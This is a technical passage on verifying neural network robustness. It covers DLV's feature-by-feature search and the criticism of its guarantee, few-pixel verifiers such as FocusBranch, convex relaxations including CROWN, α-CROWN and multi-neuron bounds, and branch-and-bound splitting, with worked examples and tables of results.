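If only one neuron changes, $u + v - 1$ is never positive, so the lead stays at 1. If both increase by 1, the ReLU outputs 1 and the lead falls to −1, which changes the class. Searching each feature separately from the original image covers five of the nine combinations and misses the only counterexample.

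DLV replaces a search of the whole region with two checks. It searches each feature for a change of class, and it compares the class at one chosen point per feature with the original class. The search of each feature cannot find the counterexample, where $u$ and $v$ are both 1, if it always starts from the original image. However, DLV can also change features one after another and keep the earlier changes. If $u$ is at 1 when DLV moves on to $v$, it reaches the counterexample, and either check can then detect the new class. If $u$ is at 0 or −1, neither check reaches it. DLV could be certain of finding the counterexample only by trying every setting of $u$ with every setting of $v$, which is the joint search that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

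### One path or many

DLV's single-path search follows a fixed order, starting with the most prominent features. The multi-path search is meant to cover all orders, but 30 features have about $3 \times 10^{32}$ orders, so the tool samples them with Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of choices, tries random continuations and returns more often to the branches that have given good results.

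Monte Carlo tree search converges in theory if it can take infinitely many samples. A real search has to stop, and the theorem gives no number of samples after which finding no counterexample would prove safety. The multi-path search may well find counterexamples that the single-path search misses, but neither is exhaustive in practice.

The extra paths are more useful for finding counterexamples close to the original image. Huang and colleagues compared DLV with the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), an attack that uses derivatives to choose which pixels to change. Both altered an image of a 7 so that the network classified it as a 3, but DLV's image was closer to the original, at a Euclidean distance of 0.14 instead of 0.17. On German traffic signs, the multi-path search took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with 79% confidence.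 It took seconds to do the same to a speed limit of 80, with 99% confidence. These counterexamples are valid regardless of the shortcuts used in the search.

Kwiatkowska's *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* describes the later approach behind DeepGame as a game in which one player chooses a feature and the other chooses pixels within it. Monte Carlo tree search, A* and Alpha-Beta pruning produce upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterexample, and the bounds approach the true value as the search continues. If the search stops early, the user still has these bounds instead of an unjustified "safe" result.

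### DLV's image experiments

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and few verification tools in 2017 could handle networks of this size. On MNIST, DLV started in the first hidden layer and varied at most 150 of the 21,632 neurons there, or 0.7%. For most images, it found that the class changed after it had altered fewer than 100 neurons, and for some, fewer than 30. With a limit of 40 neurons, DLV could search every layer through to the output and report "safe".

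For one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, the verdict depended on the limit. The researchers raised the limit from 25 neurons to 145 in steps of 20. DLV returned "safe" at every limit up to 125, but at 145 it found an image that the network classified as a truck. The earlier verdicts may still have been correct, because they covered smaller regions.

The largest network was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV started in the second layer and varied at most 20,000 of that layer's 3,211,264 neurons, or 0.6%. It reported one street sign as unsafe after 6,346 changes, when the network classified the sign as a bird house, and reported another as safe for 20,000 dimensions.

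That last verdict means that DLV changed the outputs of 20,000 selected neurons by one unit up or down, in groups of five and along a single path, and found no change of class. The other 3,191,264 neurons in the layer kept their original values. The verdict does not cover smaller changes between the grid points or most of the roughly $10^{9542}$ joint settings of the 20,000 neurons. It also gives no radius within which the photograph's pixels can change safely. The caption under the two signs is more careful than the text, since it says only that DLV could not find an adversarial example.

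Huang and colleagues also compared DLV's single-path search with two attacks, JSMA and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), on 500 MNIST images. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the network's error.

| Method | Setting | Images with a counterexample found | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | up to 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| DLV | up to 150 neurons | 79% | 0.22 |
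| DLV | up to 450 neurons | 98% | 0.27 |
| FGSM | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 17.5% | 0.08 |
| FGSM | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 70.9% | 0.15 |
| FGSM | $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 97.2% | 0.32 |
| JSMA | $\theta = 0.1$ | 92% | 0.11 |
| JSMA | $\theta = 0.4$ | 99% | 0.11 |

Some of the percentages do not quite fit the stated number of images (52.3% of 500 would be 261.5), but DLV clearly finds far more counterexamples when it can change more neurons. At the highest success rates, its counterexamples are closer to the original images than FGSM's but further away than JSMA's.

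The limit on neurons does two things in DLV. It defines the region, since only the selected neurons may change, and it determines how long DLV searches before giving up. The region with 450 neurons contains the region with 75, so more images have a counterexample in it, and the rise in DLV's success rate from 52.3% to 98% does not measure how many counterexamples the smaller searches missed. For the 47.7% of images on which the smallest search failed, we cannot tell whether the small region was safe or DLV overlooked a counterexample. Separating the two effects would have required keeping the region at 450 neurons and varying only the search. The same problem affects the FGSM results, because a larger $\epsilon$ also allows larger changes.

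### Criticism of DLV's guarantee

The DLV paper states that the method will find a misclassification if one exists, a guarantee that Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) dispute in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They credit DLV with scaling to much larger networks than earlier verifiers, but object that it assumes only some of the hidden neurons matter for each input. DLV could miss a counterexample that changes one of the neglected neurons, so in their view it can no longer give an absolute guarantee.

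The published DLV paper acknowledges discussions with both critics, and its abstract limits the guarantee to "the given region and family of manipulations". This limit answers the objection if the region includes only changes to the selected neurons. It does not resolve the problem with feature independence, because the region includes combined changes to several features, most of which DLV skips.

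The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says that discretisation always risks missing a violation unless the grid captures all the key points of the output. It concludes that the approach does not guarantee completeness and that soundness is hard to guarantee too. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), however, calls DLV "sound and complete" for the region and manipulations considered, and says the algorithm scales to networks with more than a hundred million parameters.

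Both statements in the 2021 survey have some basis in the DLV paper, but they describe different searches. The theorems apply to an exhaustive search with minimal steps. The search that ran on VGG16 used selected neurons, separate features and a single path, and the paper has no theorem showing that such a search finds every counterexample. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the cost of verification grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes larger images infeasible to verify.

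The closest thing to a reply from DLV's developers is a remark in the DeepGO paper, which two of them co-wrote. Ruan and colleagues say there that DLV's guarantee depends on local assumptions such as the minimality of manipulations. This concedes the point about the grid but does not address feature independence or the choice of path.

A simplified reimplementation of DLV in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which varies each neuron separately, avoids the problem by not treating a failed search as a proof. Its code returns "holds" only if a separate calculation of bounds on the output proves the property. If the search finds nothing, the code returns "violated" with the range of possible outputs but no counterexample. In effect, this result means "not proved", so "unknown" would be a clearer name.

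### Covering every choice of a few pixels

Verifiers can also limit how many dimensions change at once and still cover every combination. Few-pixel verification checks whether a classifier gives an image the same label when an attacker changes at most $\epsilon$ pixels, choosing any pixels and any permitted values. A proof for five pixels doesn't cover a slight brightening of the whole image, but it doesn't depend on a guess about which dimensions matter, as DLV's selection of neurons does.

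A 28 by 28 image has about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels, too many to check one by one. Calzone, a verifier from 2023, checks many sets at once by using a covering design, a collection of larger sets chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one larger set. For example, four pixels A, B, C and D form six pairs, and the three sets ABC, ABD and BCD contain all six. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same however the pixels in ABC change, it has also proved this for AB, AC and BC.

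The sets have to overlap for this to work. If a verifier divided the four pixels into separate groups AB and CD, as DLV does with its features, it would never examine the other four pairs.

Small coverings are hard to construct. For five pixels, Calzone's coverings are 8.4 times as large as a known lower limit. A later tool, CoVerD, allows the sets in a covering to differ in size and constructs the covering as it goes instead of storing it. According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), these changes made CoVerD on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at proving robustness to four changed pixels, and 5.1 times as fast for five.

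*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to split the problem before fixing which pixels change. Each sub-problem has a focus set $S$ and a level $l$, and covers every image in which at most $\epsilon - l$ of the changed pixels lie outside $S$. If the attacker changes the full $\epsilon$ pixels, at least $l$ of them must therefore lie inside $S$.

For each sub-problem, FocusBranch computes a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the correct class's true lead. To find its lowest value without trying every set of pixels, the tool works out how far each pixel could lower the function, then adds up the $l$ largest drops within the focus set and the $\epsilon - l$ largest drops among the remaining pixels. If the function is still positive after subtracting the total, the label cannot change anywhere in the sub-problem.

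Suppose the lead is 1.0, the attacker can change two pixels, and changing pixels A, B, C and D can lower the linear function by 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The worst pair is AB, with a total drop of 1.1, so the bound for the whole problem is −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness. FocusBranch can split the problem into four parts, each with one pixel as its focus set and a level of 1. For C, the largest total drop is $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, which leaves a lead of 0.2. For D, it leaves 0.3. These two results verify every pair that contains C or D, so only AB remains. In real networks, the linear function also becomes more accurate as the sub-problems get smaller.

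FocusBranch splits large focus sets with covering designs and extends small ones by one pixel at a time. Once a sub-problem has fixed all $\epsilon$ pixels and the bound still fails, FocusBranch passes it to an exact solver that goes through the on-or-off states of the ReLUs. Deng and colleagues prove that the parts always cover the whole problem, so a "verified" result is correct if the solver is sound. If the solver is also complete, the tool will eventually verify every robust instance. FocusBranch chooses its starting level heuristically, by sampling sub-problems to estimate which level will be fastest, but a bad estimate only slows the search.

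Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per instance (an hour for the largest network). They left out instances for which they already knew a counterexample. It verified 2,799 of the remaining 3,189 instances.

| Pixels changed | Sets of pixels in a 28 × 28 image | Instances | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8.0 \times 10^{7}$ | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 849 | 98.8% |
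| 5 | $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 646 | 56.8% |

Against five-pixel attacks, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 instances, compared with 375 for an improved version of CoVerD and 100 for CoVerD itself. On convolutional networks, the planner almost always chose the same starting level as the older tools, and FocusBranch benefited mainly from processing many sub-problems at once on graphics processors, not from its new way of splitting the problem. Five of the 13 networks had also been trained against few-pixel attacks, which generally makes verification easier.

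Proofs that cover every combination are still possible only for fairly small networks. Deng and colleagues put the practical limit at thousands of neurons. Most of their networks had fewer than 5,000, and the largest had 34,688. They tested the largest with only three changed pixels, and the tool verified eight of nine instances in about 13 minutes each on a server with four high-end graphics processors. The single layer of VGG16 where DLV started its search has more than 90 times as many neurons as this entire network.

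## Replacing the network's functions with simpler bounds

The linear function that FocusBranch uses in place of the network is a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and some that the network does not have. Most current verifiers rely on relaxations. A "safe" verdict from a relaxation is sound, but the extra behaviours can cause false alarms, which can leave the result for a true property at "unknown".

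Relaxations differ in how many true properties they leave unproved, and in how much time and memory each bound takes.

### Interval bounds

The relaxation that needs the least computation stores a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value, and computes them layer by layer from the input onwards. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the program uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. It then applies the ReLU to both limits.

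On the small network, $a$ is at most 1 and $b$ is at least 0, so the upper bound on $y = a - 2b$ is again 1. This is too high to prove property A ("$y$ is below 0.6"). The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

The bound is loose because it combines values that never occur together. Neuron $a$ reaches 1 only at $x = 1$, where $b$ is 0.5, not 0. In a deep network this error multiplies. Suppose one layer computes the sum and the difference of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the next layer does the same with the results. Without ReLUs, the second layer returns twice the original numbers, which lie between −2 and 2. Interval bounds give −4 to 4, because they allow the sum and the difference to be 2 at the same time. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are about 1,000 times too wide.

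### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps the connection between a neuron's input and its output. Let $z$ be the input of an unstable ReLU, with lower limit $l < 0$ and upper limit $u > 0$, and let $v$ be its output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, give the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation:

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

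The first two bounds follow the bent graph of the ReLU from below, and the third is the straight line joining its two ends. Together they enclose the smallest convex shape that contains the graph. Stable neurons need no relaxation because their graph is already a straight line.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle turns the search for the highest output into a linear program. For the small network, the constraints that matter are $a \le (x+1)/2$, $b \ge 0$ and $b \ge x - 0.5$. The highest value of $a - 2b$ is 0.75, at $x = 0.5$, where the triangle allows $a = 0.75$ although the real neuron outputs 0.5. This bound is tighter than 1 but not below 0.6, so property A stays "unknown".

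The gap between the triangle's upper side and the ReLU is largest at $z = 0$, where it is $-ul/(u-l)$. A neuron with a wider input range can have a smaller gap. Li and colleagues compare a neuron whose input runs from −2 to 18 with one whose input runs from −4 to 4. The upper line is 1.0 too high for the first neuron at an input of 8, and 2.0 too high for the second at an input of 0.

Linear programs take much longer to solve than interval bounds take to compute. Li and colleagues add that the solvers usually run on CPUs, which makes them poorly suited to verifiers that handle thousands of sub-problems at once on a GPU.

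### Linear bounds and the backward pass

Linear bound propagation avoids the solver by bounding each ReLU with only one line above and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. No single line from below can match both pieces of the ReLU, so the lower bound is $v \ge \alpha z$, where the slope $\alpha$ can be any value from 0 to 1. Two well-known versions are DeepPoly and CROWN, which comes from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018).

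The program works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the program repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. On the small network, one step is enough:

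$$y = a - 2b \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha\,(x - 0.5) = (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,x + 0.5 + \alpha.$$

The highest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input simply takes whichever limit makes the function larger. The bound depends on the slope chosen for $b$:

| Lower slope $\alpha$ for $b$ | Linear function | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5x + 0.5$ | 1 |
| 0.25 | $0.75$ | 0.75 |
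| 1 | $-1.5x + 1.5$ | 3 |

With a slope of 0.25, the effects of $x$ through the two neurons cancel. Interval bounds cannot use such cancellation because they discard $x$ after the first layer. But a poor slope can make the linear bound worse than the interval bound, as the last row shows.

Verifiers therefore need a rule for choosing slopes. Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope that minimizes the error between the lower line and the ReLU. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this gives better results than Fast-Lin. If we measure the error by area, the best slope is 0 when $l$ is further from zero than $u$, and 1 when $u$ is further. For $b$, with limits of −1.5 and 0.5, this rule picks 0 and Fast-Lin's picks 0.25.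 The resulting bounds are 1 and 0.75, so minimizing the area at one neuron does not guarantee the tightest bound on the output.

Linear bounds take more time and memory than interval bounds. The lines for each neuron depend on its limits $l$ and $u$, so the program must run a backward pass for each layer before starting the next. According to Salman and colleagues, the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. For a fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons and an MNIST image, interval bounds take 2,000 numbers, while linear bounds on the same neurons in terms of the pixels take about 1.6 million.

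The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio derive the upper line that leaves the least area between it and the curve. This is the line through the curve's two end points if it stays above the curve, and otherwise the tangent at the midpoint of the interval. If that tangent also cuts through the curve, they use the tangent that passes through the curve's lower end point.

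### Optimising the slopes

α-CROWN searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. Xu and colleagues treat every slope as adjustable and use gradients, as in training a network, to tighten the bound. On the small network, the upper bound is $1 - \alpha$ for slopes up to 0.25 and $3\alpha$ for larger ones. A search that starts at 0 therefore raises the slope to near 0.25, where the bound is lowest, at 0.75.

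Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early may leave a property unproved but can't make a "safe" verdict wrong. Each round of the search takes another backward pass, but a graphics processor can run many of these passes in parallel.

If the limits $l$ and $u$ of every neuron stay the same, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program with triangles. In the small network, both methods give 0.75. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can even give a tighter bound than a typical linear program, because it can tighten the limits in the hidden layers along with the output bound. The linear program typically takes these limits from a method that needs less computation and leaves them fixed. In their experiments, a complete verifier built on α-CROWN was about 30 times as fast as a basic one built on linear programs, and up to three times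 as fast as the best recent verifiers. Part of the speedup came from splitting many neurons at once.

### Why bounds loosen with region size and depth

A larger region gives each neuron a wider range of inputs, which makes the triangles bigger. If a neuron's input runs from $-r$ to $r$, the largest gap is $r/2$ and the triangle's area is $r^2/2$, so doubling the range doubles the gap and quadruples the area. A larger region also makes more neurons unstable, so more of them need a triangle.

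On the small network, splitting the input range at 0 makes the bounds tight enough to prove property A. For $x$ from 0 to 1, neuron $a$ is always on and needs no relaxation, while the input of $b$ runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The upper bound becomes $x - 2\alpha(x - 0.5)$, and a slope of $\alpha = 0.5$ makes this 0.5, the true maximum. For $x$ from −1 to 0, both neurons are off and $y$ is 0. Verifiers split problems when their bounds are too loose because bounds can be tighter on smaller regions.

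Depth adds to the problem because each layer's relaxation depends on the bounds from earlier layers. If the first layer's bounds are slightly too wide, the triangles in the second layer are larger than necessary, which widens the bounds in the third. Salman and colleagues expect this to affect very deep and recurrent networks in particular. They name two further causes: every unstable neuron adds some error, and each triangle relies on separate bounds for its neuron, which ignore how neurons in the same layer vary together.

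### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had developed many ways to choose lines and slopes. Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, can never give a tighter bound than the linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron. They also proved that the same limit applies to the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem, which optimises multipliers instead of the neurons' values. Some researchers had hoped to avoid the limit by working with the dual.

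They then measured the limit by solving the linear program as tightly as possible. Their method, LP-ALL, solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron to find its lower and upper bounds, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time.

The table below shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The third column gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which an exact solver found a counterexample. The other columns give the share that each method failed to prove robust. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour per problem. The fast method is a form of linear bound propagation.

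| Training | Radius | Known errors | Unproved by exact solver | Unproved by LP-ALL | Unproved by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 6.11% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

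For the network trained on attacked images with a radius of 0.1, LP-ALL left 61.59% of the test images unproved, compared with 34.37% for the exact solver. So for at least 27% of the images, the property is true but no method in this family can prove it. LP-ALL took far more computation than the fast method but recovered only about 10%.

A second experiment measured how large a radius around an image could be proved free of counterexamples. On ten MNIST images, the proven radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded, for networks trained normally or on attacked images. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. This comparison is less informative than the first because the attack may have missed closer counterexamples, in which case the proven radius is closer to the true one than these ratios indicate.

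The barrier also applies to α-CROWN. α-CROWN can beat linear programs that use hidden-layer limits from a method that takes little computation, but LP-ALL computes the best limits that triangles allow. The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each activation function separately, and it does not restrict verifiers that split the problem. It hardly matters for networks trained to have tight bounds, as the last row of the table shows.

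### Relaxing more than one number at a time

One way past the barrier is to consider a neuron's inputs separately instead of only their sum. Take $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the sum and the output are both 0, but the triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1. Adding the inequality $v \le x_2 + 1$, which holds for all inputs in this range, forces $v$ to be 0 at this point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation for single neurons and a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, that uses the full relaxation.

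Multi-neuron relaxations instead cover several neurons of a layer together. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes them as the smallest convex shape that contains all joint inputs and outputs of the group. For the two neurons of the small network, one side of this shape is the inequality

$$3a - 2b \le x + 1.$$

The inequality holds for every $x$ from −1 to 1, which we can check at −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, the ends of the straight pieces. The triangles' worst case, with $x = 0.5$, $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0$, violates it, since $2.25$ is more than $1.5$. Adding the inequality to the triangles lowers the highest possible output from 0.75 to 0.5, which proves property A without splitting.

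An inequality of this kind, called a cutting plane, removes part of the relaxation without excluding anything the network can actually do. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, uses two methods for finding cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. GCP-CROWN gets them from a solver for problems with whole-number variables, and BICCOS infers them from splits the verifier has already made.

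Joint relaxations take a lot of computation because there are many possible groups of neurons, and the shape for each group becomes more complicated as the group grows. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. k-ReLU, the first multi-neuron relaxation, therefore covers at most $k$ unstable neurons at a time.

Even unlimited resources would not make this approach complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that a convex relaxation can miss the true bound even when it covers all the neurons in each layer jointly. In their example, the first layer's outputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce. But (1, 1) lies halfway between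 (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex shape containing both points also contains (1, 1), where the result is 0.

The small network avoids this problem because its output is a linear function of a single ReLU layer. In deeper networks, the error can be arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that span any fixed number of layers and to activation functions such as the sigmoid. They also show that exact bounds can be recovered by dividing the input region into convex parts or by rewriting the network with additional ReLU neurons that do not change its output. With single-neuron relaxations, the first method needs more parts and the second cannot produce exact bounds.

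### Choosing which neurons to treat jointly

If joint relaxations take too much computation to apply to every neuron, a verifier can reserve them for the few that matter most. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tests this idea in Marabou, an existing verifier. Its method, PMNR, starts with DeepPoly's bounds. If these are inconclusive, it scores each unstable neuron, picks the layer with the highest total score, and selects the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

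The scores come from a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. Such rules are meant to identify the neurons whose loose bounds hurt verification most, and Shmuel and Katz reasoned that the same neurons would benefit most from a joint relaxation. PMNR estimates the range of the output with each neuron on and with it off, and combines the results into that neuron's score.

PMNR then constructs inequalities that involve several of the selected neurons. Each neuron has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, and at least two coefficients are not zero. Two neurons allow 4 combinations of coefficients, three allow 20 and four allow 72 (counting sign-flipped versions separately), so the researchers stopped at three. For each inequality, PMNR computes the tightest bound for every combination of the selected neurons being on or off, and keeps the loosest of these bounds so that the inequality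 holds in all cases. It then uses linear programs to tighten the bounds throughout the network, and repeats the whole process up to ten times.

In a worked example with two inputs and five hidden neurons, the property holds if the output is never negative. DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which neither proves nor disproves the property. PMNR uses eight inequalities for two selected neurons and narrows the range to between 0.1 and 26.1, which proves it. Treating nearly all the neurons jointly takes 12 inequalities and gives the same range.

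Shmuel and Katz ran three versions of Marabou on 344 robustness problems for MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each. The versions differed only in how they computed the initial bounds, and all could split the problem afterwards. In the table, "all neurons" means that nearly all unstable neurons were relaxed jointly, in consecutive groups. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small fraction.

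| Network's activation functions | Hidden neurons | Problems | Solved with DeepPoly | Solved with PMNR | Solved with all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU (5 layers) | 500 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU (8 layers) | 800 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (14 layers) | 392 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign, maximum | 511 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear, softmax | 586 | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
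| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid | 280 | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

PMNR solved 99 more problems than DeepPoly, but 65 of those were on the eight-layer network. It was usually slower on easy problems, which didn't need the extra bounds. The relaxation that treats all neurons jointly can prove more than PMNR if it has time to finish, but it mostly timed out. On the network with a softmax function, it solved all 36 problems, seven more than PMNR, but took an average of 6,485 seconds per problem instead of 54.

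A poor choice of neurons cannot make a "safe" verdict wrong, because every inequality holds whichever neurons it involves. How the choice compares with other current methods remains open. Shmuel and Katz tested only MNIST networks with at most 800 neurons, did not use graphics processors, and left a comparison with k-ReLU and β-CROWN for future work.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers describe all the values a layer can take as a geometric shape and compute how each layer changes it. A zonotope is a shape with a centre and a list of directions in which it can stretch by a limited amount. For a ReLU, this amounts to two parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin. Neuron $a$ of the small network becomes

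$$a = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25\,e, \qquad -1 \le e \le 1,$$

where $e$ stands for the unknown error. With a second error term for $b$, the zonotope puts $y$ between −0.5 and 0.75. The triangle relaxation gives the same two limits here, but zonotopes can also be looser. For $a$ alone, the zonotope gives a range of −0.5 to 1, while the triangle gives 0 to 1, because the lower of the two parallel lines goes below zero although a ReLU never does. Zonotopes need no linear programs and run well on graphics processors, but every unstable neuron adds another error term to store.

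A star set also has a centre and directions, but it allows any linear constraints on how far the shape extends along those directions. It can therefore represent the triangle's three inequalities exactly, but computing the bounds requires solving linear programs. If a verifier splits each unstable neuron instead of relaxing it, star sets can describe the network's outputs exactly, though the number of sets can double with every split.

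Both shapes remain in use. In VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT (third place) and CORA (sixth) relied on zonotopes, and NNV (fifth) on star sets. NNV starts with a coarse relaxation and tries a tighter one if the property remains unproved. It attempts the exact calculation only as a last resort, for networks that allow it, so it uses the most time and memory on the instances that the relaxations leave at "unknown".

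## Splitting the problem into cases and choosing what to split first

When a relaxation is too loose to prove a true property, most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are usually tighter. A verifier that splits the wrong neurons may time out on an instance it would have solved in seconds with better choices.

### The algorithm

Branch and bound keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. The verifier repeats these steps:

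1. Take a subproblem from the list. If the list is empty, return "safe".
2. Bound the output over the subproblem. If the bound proves the property there, discard the subproblem and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the relaxation gives the worst output. If the network violates the property there, return "unsafe" with this counterexample.
4. If it does not, choose a neuron or an input to split, add both halves of the subproblem to the list and go back to step 1.

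If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

A neuron split creates one subproblem in which a ReLU is on and one in which it is off. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this as setting a true-or-false variable for the neuron. An input split cuts one input's interval in two. Either way, the subproblems form a tree with the original problem at its root.

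### Why neuron splits always lead to a verdict

A "safe" verdict is correct because the two halves of a split together cover the whole subproblem, and the verifier discards a subproblem only after a sound bound has proved the property there. An "unsafe" verdict is correct because the verifier has run the network on the counterexample.

The search also always ends, because each split fixes one neuron, so no path through the tree has more splits than there are unstable neurons. Once all of them are fixed, the network is linear, and so are the conditions that define the case. An exact linear programming solver can then show that the highest output satisfies the property, that a real input violates it, or that no input meets the conditions. The verifier is therefore complete, since it never has to return "unknown".

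Zhang and colleagues give a similar proof, although they use "completeness" for the correctness of "unsafe" verdicts and treat termination separately.

### When to split inputs instead

Input splits have no such natural end, because a program can always cut an interval again. They lead to a verdict if the bounds approach the true output as the pieces shrink in every dimension, and if the worst output does not lie exactly on the property's limit. If the property holds with room to spare, the bounds will prove it on all sufficiently small pieces. If an input violates the property by some margin, nearby inputs do too, and a program that tests one point in each piece will eventually find a violation.

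On the small network, interval bounds prove property A ("$y$ is below 0.6") after five cuts, each through the middle of a piece. The six pieces meet at 0, 0.5, 0.5625, 0.625 and 0.75. The same program never proves the true property that $y$ is at most 0.5, because the interval bound on a piece from 0.5 to $0.5 + h$ is $0.5 + h$, which is above 0.5 however small $h$ is. Splitting on neurons and using an exact solver settles this property in at most four cases.

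Input splits work well for networks with few inputs. They work with any activation function, and each split can tighten the bounds on many neurons at once. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes, but doing this for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image gives about $10^{236}$, so verifiers usually split neurons for images.

PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). CLIPPER, the tool in Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's *Closing the Loop* (2026), also combines the two for networks that control a machine over many time steps, splitting the network's neurons and the range of states the machine can be in.

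### Carrying the splits into the bounds

Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error and restricts the inputs to those for which the neuron is on (or off). Ordinary linear bound propagation uses only the first effect because, as Akinwande and colleagues explain, it bounds each neuron independently and cannot pass on the conditions that splits impose.

This can leave a verifier stuck. Suppose neuron $a$ of the small network is on and $b$ is off, so that $y = x$. Neuron $b$ is off only if $x$ is at most 0.5, so $y$ is at most 0.5 in this case. But a verifier that ignores this condition maximizes $x$ over the whole range from −1 to 1 and gets a bound of 1. Property A remains unproved, and there is no neuron left to split.

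β-CROWN solves this by adding the condition to the bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Because $0.5 - x$ is never negative when $b$ is off, adding a multiple of it cannot make the upper bound too low:

$$y = x \;\le\; x + \beta\,(0.5 - x).$$

For $x$ between −1 and 1, the highest value of the right-hand side is 1 if $\beta = 0$, 0.75 if $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.5 if $\beta = 1$. The last is the true maximum and proves property A. In general, the verifier adds one such term for each split neuron. The result is still a linear function of the inputs, so the verifier can bound it without a linear-program solver. It uses gradients to adjust the multipliers and the slopes $\alpha$ from α-CROWN together. The bound is valid even if the adjustment stops early.

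### Which neuron to split first

Before any split, the best linear bound on the small network is 0.75. Splitting $a$ first proves property A in two cases, with bounds of 0.5 when $a$ is on and 0 when it is off. The effect of splitting $b$ first depends on whether the verifier also updates the limits on $a$.

| First split | Case | Bound on $y$ with the original limits on the other neuron | Bound on $y$ with updated limits |
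|---|---|---|---|
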